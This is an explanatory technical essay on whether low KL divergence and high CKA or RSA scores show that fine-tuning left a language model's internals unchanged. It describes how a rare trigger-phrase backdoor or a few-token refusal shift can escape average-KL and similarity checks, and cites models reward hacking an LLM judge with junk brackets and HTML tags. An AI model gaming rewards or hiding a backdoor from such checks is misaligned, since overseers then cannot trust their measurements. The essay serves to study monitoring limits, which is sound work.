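# Can a small output divergence from the reference model hide large internal change?

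## The KL penalty, the reference model and internal change

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, or token, given the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, avoid harmful answers or solve problems more reliably. During this second stage, they often keep a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference model. They measure how far the output probabilities of the model in training, called the policy, have moved from those of the reference model. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and many training recipes add a penalty that grows with it.

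A small KL divergence means that the two models give similar probabilities to the outputs on which they were compared. Because KL divergence depends only on output probabilities, a small value does not by itself imply that training left the model's internals mostly unchanged, or that the model cannot have picked up a new tendency.

### From representation to probability

A model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, the activations, and this vector is its representation of the input at that layer. The last representation, h, determines the next token. For every token in its vocabulary the model stores a vector u, the token's unembedding, and the product u · h gives that token a score, its logit. The model then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

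p(token) = exp(u · h) / (sum of exp(u′ · h) over every token u′ in the vocabulary)

If the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no", with unembeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and h is (3, 1), then the logits are 3 and 1 and the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their logs.

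### The penalised objective

In reinforcement learning (RL) the policy writes responses, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the first approach to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They replaced the plain reward r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x with

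R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the response and ρ(y|x) the probability the reference model gives it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the KL divergence, so training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖ρ).

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). One extra point of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 72 billion at β = 0.04. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of the values common in RLVR and treats β = 1 as a stress test. Real runs stop short of the optimum, and Ziegler and colleagues measured a sizeable gap after two million sampled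 continuations. But the objective depends only on output probabilities, so any network that produces the optimal ones scores equally well, whatever representations it uses.

β does not determine how far the policy moves, either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. In some experiments they therefore set a KL target and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% per update, raising it when KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below.

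### Direction, estimation and units

The divergence in the penalty is

KL(π‖ρ) = sum over responses y of π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

The weights are the policy's probabilities, so the sum grows large when the policy often produces something that the reference model almost never would. The opposite direction, KL(ρ‖π), uses the reference model's probabilities as weights and grows large when the policy stops producing something that the reference model often produces. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.1, KL(π‖ρ) is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and KL(ρ‖π) is only 0.10. If the policy instead cuts an answer from 0.1 to 0.001, the two values swap. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that KL(ρ‖π) needs an average over the reference model's responses, which is hard to estimate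 from the policy's samples, and that RLHF rarely uses it.

Developers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate KL from samples. Lambert describes the standard procedure in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The policy generates a response, and both models process its tokens. The estimate for that response is the sum, over its tokens, of the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's. This estimate can be negative for a single response, even though its true average, the KL, cannot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token.

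This log-ratio, called k1, is correct on average but noisy. Two common alternatives are k2, half the squared log-ratio, and k3, which equals ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ). For a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model, k1 is 0.69, k2 is 0.24 and k3 is 0.19. The choice matters more for training than for reporting. Liu and colleagues prove that k1, used directly as a loss, does not pull the policy towards the reference model, because the reference term vanishes on differentiation. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, uses k3 as a loss, and its pull levels off as a response becomes likelier than under the reference model. When the response is a thousand times likelier, the coefficient is about 1, whereas in the exact gradient of the KL divergence it is 6.9. When a token has instead become much rarer than under the reference model, k3 can produce enormous updates, and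 *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, introduces a correction for this. Two training recipes with the same β may therefore constrain the policy to quite different degrees.

Units cause more confusion than estimators. A KL figure can be judged small or large only if its unit and the length of the responses are known. KL adds up over tokens, as log-probabilities do, so an average of 0.01 nats per token, which looks negligible, comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. The policy's responses are then, in geometric mean, exp(10) or about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues also aimed for 10 nats when they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a happier tone, but their continuations were only 24 tokens long, so the target was about 0.4 nats per token. Human judges preferred the trained model's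 continuations for 88% of excerpts. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), early RLHF work penalised KL per response, and per-token penalties became popular as reasoning models began to write much longer texts.

### What the penalty is for, and who still uses it

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Staying close to that text limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors. They also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the people judging style were not asked to check. Without the penalty, GPT-2 scored well on a sentiment reward by writing strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

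Fluent text can still be bad. In one of their runs, a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training favored text with low ratings while keeping the model close to natural language. The model learned to write sexually explicit continuations to every prompt, even innocent ones. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

More recent evidence on reward errors comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues' *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a KL penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. The 0.5-billion-parameter models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge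 with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty helped much less at this size, where accuracy was 24.2% with it and 20.7% without it. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to the larger model's.

That contrast partly explains why practice has split. Lambert describes the KL penalty as standard in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Many developers have dropped it in RLVR. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the restriction is unnecessary because training for long chains of reasoning takes the model far from its starting point anyway. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open-weight Chinese model, removes the term "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work at a command line, sets β to zero. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that this choice involved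 a trade-off, since a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

Others keep some penalty. The DeepSeek developers vary its strength by domain and find that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, compares two runs. In the run without a penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. The second run started with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.005 and reduced it to zero by step 80. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept rising after the first run's accuracy had levelled off.

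Other papers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and stall learning in long runs, and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy. In *FABSVer* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, the policy became the new reference at steps 273, 546 and 819. The recorded KL dropped to roughly zero each time, though the policy itself had not changed. A low KL just after step 819 therefore does not measure distance from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues show that the ideal policy after i such stages is the same as after a single stage with β divided by i, so in theory that distance can be considerable.

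Many recipes for training agents also limit a different divergence, between the model being updated and the slightly older or differently implemented version that generated the training responses. Lambert sees the field's attention shifting to this divergence. Limiting it constrains each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large total change.

Developers can also measure KL without penalising it. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, where the developers only logged the KL, which rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. He also describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who compared models after training and found that KL(ρ‖π) on the new task's prompts predicted how much the models had forgotten of older tasks, with an R² of 0.96. KL measured this way reflects where training led. Under a penalty, and still more under a controller with a KL target, the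 developers partly impose the low value, so it is correspondingly weaker evidence of how strongly the reward pushed the model to change.

### Three questions and a rotation

Discussions of whether a small KL shows that "little has changed" tend to run three questions together.

To test whether the representations differ even though the outputs match on the tested prompts, researchers run both models on the same inputs and compare the activations, for instance with the similarity scores CKA and RSA.

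A KL measured on one set of prompts can miss changes in behaviour on others. A model might answer English questions exactly as before but have lost much of its Finnish, and a KL measured on English prompts would not reflect the loss. Testing more prompts gives direct evidence of whether behaviour has changed elsewhere.

Internal change can mean a change in a latent disposition, a tendency to behave in some way that ordinary test prompts do not bring out. The clearest example is a backdoor, which has no effect until a particular trigger appears in the input. If a disposition has changed, behaviour must differ on some untested prompt. But behaviour can also differ on an untested prompt when no disposition has changed, as the lost Finnish illustrates. The size of a shift in representations is a poor proxy for either kind of change, because a large shift may leave every disposition intact and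 a slight one may alter a disposition that matters.

For the representations at least, the mathematics gives an immediate answer: they can change while the outputs stay exactly the same. Return to the model with two tokens, where h = (3, 1). Rotate the representation by 90 degrees, so that h becomes (−1, 3), and rotate the unembeddings with it, so that "yes" becomes (0, 1) and "no" becomes (−1, 0). The logits are still 3 and 1. The same works between two layers. If a layer outputs h and the next multiplies it by a matrix W, one can make the first layer output Rh, for any rotation R, and replace W with WRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, the product is Wh as before. (The next operation has to be linear; a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately generally blocks the trick, though renumbering the coordinates still works.)

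After such a rotation, the KL divergence is zero in both directions on every prompt, tested or not, and no disposition has changed. Yet almost every activation has a new value, and a classifier that reads the first coordinate of h would now get −1 instead of 3. Two models can therefore have the same outputs but different representations. This difference is harmless because a rotation preserves every distance and angle between the representations of different inputs. A useful comparison of two models must ignore such differences but still detect changes in how the representations of inputs are positioned relative to one another.

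## How CKA and RSA compare two models' representations

To compare a trained model with its reference model, researchers give both the same n inputs and record each input's representation at a chosen layer. A language model computes a vector for every token, so they must pick one token or average over several. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a sentence in the second-to-last layer. The vectors form two tables, X and Y, one per model, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. For CKA, researchers subtract each column's mean, which leaves only the positions of the inputs relative to one another.

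Comparing X with Y entry by entry would make the rotated model of the previous section look different from the original. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoid this by first comparing the inputs with each other inside each model, then comparing the two sets of results. RSA comes from neuroscience. *Representational geometry*, a review from that field, explains that RSA lets researchers compare two brains, or a brain and a computer model, without first working out which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other.

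### Linear CKA

CKA starts from the dot product of the centred representations of each pair of inputs. These products fill an n × n table called a Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ for one model and L = YYᵀ for the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. In its linear form it is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, with each treated as one long vector:

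CKA(X, Y) = (sum of K_ij · L_ij over all i and j) / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only when the two Gram matrices are proportional.

Rotating X by a matrix R does not change CKA, because XR(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying every activation by the same constant does not change it either, since the constant cancels. If training adds the same vector to every representation, centring removes it. CKA therefore stays at 1 even when one of these changes affects later computation. The rotation in the previous section preserved the outputs only because the unembeddings rotated with it, and a vector added to every representation can alter what later layers compute.

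Researchers can replace the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. It shrinks towards zero for distant pairs, so with a small σ the score depends mainly on close neighbours. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) found 12 versions of CKA in five code packages, and scores for the same two datasets varied widely between versions. A CKA of 0.9 in one paper may therefore not indicate the same degree of similarity as a CKA of 0.9 in another.

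### RSA

RSA starts from distances. Researchers compute the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances per model. They then rank the distances within each model and correlate the ranks (a Spearman correlation):

RSA(X, Y) = corr(rank of D^X_ij, rank of D^Y_ij) over all pairs i < j

Here D^X_ij is the distance between inputs i and j in model X. RSA depends only on the order of the distances. If the distances between three inputs are 2, 3 and 4 in one model, and 5, 20 and 24 for the same pairs in the other, RSA is exactly 1, while linear CKA is 0.97.

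Uniform scaling cannot change RSA, because it preserves the order of the distances. A rotation can change RSA under some distance measures. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but many studies, including Wu and Khosla's, use one minus the correlation between the two vectors' entries. That calculation subtracts each vector's average across dimensions, which a rotation can change. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, mention this sensitivity to rotation as a practical difference between RSA and CKA.

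Otherwise the two measures are closely related. Squaring the Euclidean distances and centring the rows and columns of the distance table gives the centred Gram matrix multiplied by −2. Taking the cosine between two such tables, instead of correlating ranks, gives exactly linear CKA.

### CCA, Procrustes alignment and nearest neighbours

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the inputs' coordinates correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. CCA is more permissive than CKA because its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches some directions a hundredfold and shrinks others. A newly fitted linear classifier could undo such a transformation, so CCA suits questions about what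 a linear classifier can read from a representation, and the theorems on models close in KL are stated in terms of it.

This permissiveness has a cost. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure of this kind gives the same score for any representations of full rank. A layer with 4,096 dimensions would need well over 4,096 prompts. They also trained ten identical image classifiers from different random starting points, and checked whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time and the CCA variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. (In transformers, the architecture behind language models, all the measures passed the test.)

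Procrustes alignment rotates one set of representations until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the remaining distance:

d²(X, Y) = minimum over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

Researchers usually scale both tables to length 1 first. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes that Procrustes requires both systems to have the same number of dimensions, and that projecting them to a common number is itself a consequential choice. A model and its fine-tuned copy already have the same number of dimensions, so they need no projection.

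Nearest-neighbour overlap discards distances altogether. For each input i, researchers list the k closest inputs in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and compute the average share that appears in both lists:

overlap = (1/nk) · sum over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of forgetting, defines CKNNA, a variant of CKA computed only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

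*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders several of these criteria by strictness. If two models match in all distances up to scale, they also match in the order of those distances, and matching in order implies having the same neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. The ordering also does not carry over to imperfect scores, as a small example shows.

### A new feature that barely moves CKA

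Suppose the reference model's representations X vary along one direction, with variance 1. Training keeps that direction and adds another at right angles to it, uncorrelated with the first and with variance s. Dividing every product by the number of inputs, which cancels in the final ratio, gives:

- YᵀX = (1, 0), whose squared length is 1
- XᵀX = 1
- YᵀY = a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and s, whose length is √(1 + s²)

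So CKA = 1/√(1 + s²). At s = 0.05 this is 0.9988, which most readers would take to mean that nothing had happened.

Suppose the new coordinate is about +0.22 for the half of the inputs that have some property and −0.22 for the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.05. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from representations, can then identify the property from Y without error. If the property is independent of the old direction, a probe on X can do no better than chance.

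This is because a few high-variance directions can decide the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as a sum of overlaps between the two models' principal components, the directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them, with each overlap multiplied by the variances of both components. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends on the square of a perturbed component's variance, whereas a score closely related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself. In the example, that score is 1/√(1 + s), or 0.976, which is about twenty times as far below 1 as CKA is.

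With about a thousand inputs, neighbour overlap drops to about 0.5, while CKA is 0.9988. This is because about half of each input's ten nearest neighbours in X lie on the other side of the new feature and are no longer among its ten nearest in Y.

Real representations vary along many directions, so an even larger change can leave CKA high. If X had ten equally strong directions instead of one, CKA would be 1/√(1 + s²/10), and adding a new direction with 45% of the variance of each old one would lower CKA only to 0.99.

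### Deleting components and moving points

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found the same weakness in a trained model. The researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, starting with the smallest. They counted the loss as detected once a measure's distance between the original and damaged representations exceeded its distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the loss only when 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes detected it at about 85% of components, when accuracy was down to 70%, and a weighted form of CCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

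The threshold in this test is lenient for comparing a model with an earlier copy of itself. The two start from identical weights, so researchers can use a tighter baseline, such as two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed. The test would then detect the deletions earlier, but CKA would still give small components little weight.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether distances between models' representations on ordinary inputs predict differences in behaviour on other inputs. They used 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances measured only on ordinary sentences still correlated with the differences in accuracy on the trick sentences, with rank correlations of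 0.57 for weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. In a harder test, where the models also differed in their pretraining seeds and the target was accuracy on antonyms or on numbers, no measure's correlation reached 0.25. Similarity on ordinary inputs can therefore give some information about behaviour on other inputs, but not enough to reliably find an unknown change.

CKA can also fall when hardly anything has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA approaches a limit as a subset of the points moves further and further in a single direction. In that limit, the moved points account for nearly all the variance and so largely determine the score. If one typical point out of n moves, the limit is roughly √m/n, where m is the effective number of dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and m = 25, that is 0.0005.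 They confirmed the effect on an image classifier, where moving one image's representation drove CKA almost to zero, though they acknowledge that the point had to move a long way.

In a more realistic case, Davari and colleagues shifted the representations of a whole class of images. The shift did not cross the boundaries between classes, so the same linear classifier still sorted over 90% of the images correctly, but CKA again fell quickly towards zero. If the next layer's weights were at right angles to the shift, its output would not change.

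Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change its CKA scores deliberately. A distillation loss kept its outputs close to those of the original network, much as a KL penalty would, while a second loss pushed the CKA between its layers towards a chosen pattern. Raising or lowering the similarity between all layers reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point from the original 85.9%. They could even make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree. These scores compared layers within one image network, so the experiment does not show that ordinary fine-tuning produces such effects. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter the problematic transformations. They advise particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as it is for anyone checking a downloaded model for a backdoor.

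### Few inputs and many dimensions

The standard CKA estimate is also biased upward, and the bias grows with the width of a layer. The diagonal of the Gram matrix holds each input's dot product with itself, which is always positive and usually large. Two unrelated models therefore have similar diagonals, and in high dimensions these outweigh the off-diagonal entries. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for random data that reduces to p/(p + n + 1) for two unrelated sets of p-dimensional vectors over n inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 inputs, the CKA between two such sets is about 0.89. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the CKA between unrelated models is usually lower than this, but it is rarely zero.

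The main danger in comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy is that unrelated representations can also score high, which compresses the scale. If they would score 0.89, then a score of 0.95 looks like near-identity but is almost halfway from a perfect score of 1 to chance.

Debiased CKA corrects this by setting the diagonals to zero and adjusting the centring to match. It can range from −1 to 1. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it stayed near zero for random matrices of every width, while standard CKA rose with the number of columns. They also compared image networks with human brain recordings. When they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, standard CKA barely changed for one type of recording, but debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity.

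Shuffling works as a check on any measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle one model's inputs 200 times, recompute the score each time and treat a high quantile of those scores as zero. If researchers search all pairs of layers and report the best match, the shuffled runs must include the same search, because the highest of many chance scores exceeds a typical one. Nearest-neighbour overlap needs much less correction, because its chance level for k neighbours among n inputs is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

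### Local and global similarity

Gröger and colleagues built this calibration to test a popular claim that the representations of different AI models grow more alike as the models become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on images and their captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs.

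Shi and colleagues dispute half of this. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend, because the chance level of the maximum also varies between models. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether global structure converges.

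They also found that adding inputs while keeping k fixed usually lowers neighbour overlap, because each input's ten nearest neighbours are then closer and the measure tests a finer scale. Two overlap figures are therefore comparable only if k and the number of inputs, n, both match, or at least the ratio of k to n does. Similarly, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that CKA with a narrow RBF kernel depends more on the particular images chosen than linear CKA does. Even with 30,000 images, it varied slightly more than linear CKA did with 10,000.

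Wu and Khosla measured both local and global similarity with a form of RSA that counts only pairs of inputs within a given neighbourhood. Across 16 language models, the average score over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. The average was about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 0.5% of the sentences, and 0.31 in neighbourhoods covering 20%. These results are compatible with those of Gröger and colleagues, who studied how similarity changes with capability rather than whether it is higher at the local or global scale.

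These figures come from separately trained models, which would be expected to differ far more than a policy and its reference model, so they can't be used to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Like the added direction example, they show that a global similarity score can be fairly high even when two models differ considerably in the finer distinctions they represent between inputs. A planted trigger, or a tendency that appears only in certain requests, might well be one of these finer distinctions.

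### Reading the scores

A high linear CKA is good evidence that training preserved the broad arrangement of the tested inputs along the directions in which they vary most. It cannot rule out a new feature with little variance, and it doesn't cover untested inputs. High scores between successive checkpoints also don't guarantee a high score between the first and the last. The arccosine of CKA is a true distance, and a CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8.1 degrees. Ten such steps could in principle add up to 81 degrees, or a CKA of 0.16. This matters for training recipes that periodically replace the reference model.

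A low score, once corrected for bias, means that the representations of the tested inputs have moved relative to one another, but the model's behaviour may not have changed. A few extreme inputs may have lowered the score, or later layers may cancel the shift. Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs tests the first possibility. Measuring neighbour overlap also helps test it, because one displaced point can alter only a few neighbour lists. Davari and colleagues likewise recommend using several measures together.

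Differences in CKA between prompt sets are the easiest to misread, because they can appear even when training changed the model by the same amount on each set. Suppose CKA is 0.99 on general prompts but 0.8 on medical ones. Medical prompts resemble one another, so they lack the large differences of topic that dominate a general set, and a change of the same size makes up more of the remaining variance. In the earlier example, a new direction with variance 0.05 left CKA at 0.9988. The same change would give 0.71 on a narrower set of prompts where the old direction also had a variance of only 0.05.

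To show that a change is concentrated in one domain, researchers need the same number of prompts in each set and a baseline for each, such as the score between two harmless fine-tuning runs. If the score on medical prompts falls further below its baseline than the score on general prompts does, the difference is much more likely to come from training. Narrow sets remove the variation between topics, which makes a small change easier to detect but also makes the scores misleading without a baseline.

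## What a small average KL allows on rare prompts and rare outputs

KL divergence can miss a rare change because it averages over prompts, responses and tokens, much as CKA can miss a change that accounts for little of the variance. A small KL still puts a firm limit on how often the trained model can do something that its reference model seldom does.

### The limit on a single event

Take any event that a reader could check in a response, such as a slur or a recommendation of a particular company. Suppose the reference model produces it with probability p and the policy with probability q. Then

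q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π‖ρ)

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability q and the other with probability p. The inequality is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that discarding detail cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the discarded detail is everything about the response except whether the event occurred. A policy reaches the limit if and only if it multiplies the probability of every response containing the event by the same factor and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by a second common factor.

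The highest probability that the policy can give the event works out as follows:

| Probability under the reference model | With a KL of 0.1 nats per response | With a KL of 10 nats per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 72% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 52% |
| 1 in 10⁸⁷ (200 nats) | 0.05% | 5% |

With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, a one-in-a-million event can become about 12,000 times more frequent than under the reference model. If the event is a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the highest probability it can reach falls by far less than a thousandfold, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the reference probability. At 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for 24-token continuations, a one-in-a-million event can become the usual outcome.

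Removing a behaviour takes even less KL. If the reference model adds a warning to 1% of its responses, the policy can stop adding warnings altogether with a KL of −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats.

The limit applies to the true KL, but developers see only an estimate. If an event's probability has risen from one in a million to 1.2%, there is a 30% chance that 100 sampled responses don't include it, in which case the estimate will be close to zero.

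### One prompt in a million

Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger phrase, and the policy always answers it with the same text, to which the reference model gives a probability of exp(−200). The divergence on that prompt is 200 nats, about the same as for a fixed sequence of 20 tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 each. This adds 0.0002 nats to the average over all prompts, which would raise an average KL of 0.1 to 0.1002.

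A developer who measures KL on 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of never drawing the trigger, in which case the trigger has no effect on the measured KL. If the trigger turns up once, the estimate rises by 0.02 nats, which the developer might mistake for noise. The developer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of drawing the trigger at least once. Someone planting a backdoor can also choose a phrase that no ordinary user would type, so even an exact average over ordinary prompts would miss it.

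The event limit still holds here if p and q are rates over all prompts. But then it restricts only how often the planted response appears overall, which is already only once in a million prompts.

Theoretical work often assumes a stricter constraint than a small average KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) constrains the largest KL over everything the model might observe. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the limit to hold for every prompt separately. A guarantee proved under such a constraint does not carry over to a model whose developers report only an average KL.

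A KL penalty discourages a backdoor when the trigger appears during training. With β = 0.04, a 200-nat divergence on a prompt lowers the reward for that prompt by 8 points. The penalty doesn't discourage the backdoor if the trigger never appears. It also doesn't help if the reference model already has the backdoor, because then the two models agree even on the trigger.

### The first few tokens

An average over tokens can hide just as much. Suppose the reference model would begin its answer with "Sure" and gives "Sorry" a probability of one in a thousand. The policy always begins with "Sorry" and then continues exactly as the reference model would after that word. The first token contributes 6.9 nats to the KL and the next 499 contribute nothing. The average is 0.014 nats per token, although the answer has changed from compliance to refusal.

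Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which refuse harmful requests, with the base versions they were trained from. They gave both versions 330 harmful instructions with ready-made harmful answers and computed the KL at each token of the answer. The KL was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

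Those few tokens strongly affect whether the response is harmful. When the researchers made the Llama base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. When they gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42% of cases. Once past the opening, it continued much as the base model would. A penalty computed on the policy's own responses barely covers this situation, because a model that refuses almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer.

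The researchers then trained the chat model to return to a refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This raised its KL from the base model at later tokens and cut the rate of harmful continuations to 3% when five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied. They also tested a fine-tuning loss that held the first five tokens close to the original chat model and constrained later tokens much less. After fine-tuning with this loss on 100 harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 5% of test requests, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning. Which tokens a constraint covers can therefore matter more than the size of the average divergence.

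Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers an explanation for the concentration. The expected harm of a response, given the tokens so far, changes with each new token. Young calls the average squared change at position t the harm information, I_t. The training gradient at a position depends on how much the choice of token there affects the expected harm. If the opening words determine whether the response will be harmful, I_t is zero from then on, and the harm term in the objective provides no gradient for later tokens. Young proves that when the weight λ on harm is small, the KL at position t is at most on the order of λ² · I_t.

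The derivation treats each position as if it had its own parameters. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so training on the first tokens can also change the model's predictions for later ones. Young acknowledges that the result describes where training applies pressure, which may differ from where behaviour changes.

Young seems to go too far in drawing the broader conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly at almost every position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO. Preference pairs can contain complete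 unsafe responses, so their later tokens may provide a training signal even if the model would rarely write them.

Training on mathematics produces similarly sparse changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions in one version and at more than 83% in the other, whose training had no KL penalty. The average divergence was highest near the start of responses and rose slightly again towards the end, though individual responses had peaks throughout.

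The team then let the base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two diverged sharply. With the more conservatively trained version, replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices brought accuracy back to 8%. Most of the trained model's new first choices at these positions were already among the base model's top three, so they added little KL. The average KL per token can therefore be low even when accuracy differs threefold.

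### Extreme rewards at a tiny KL

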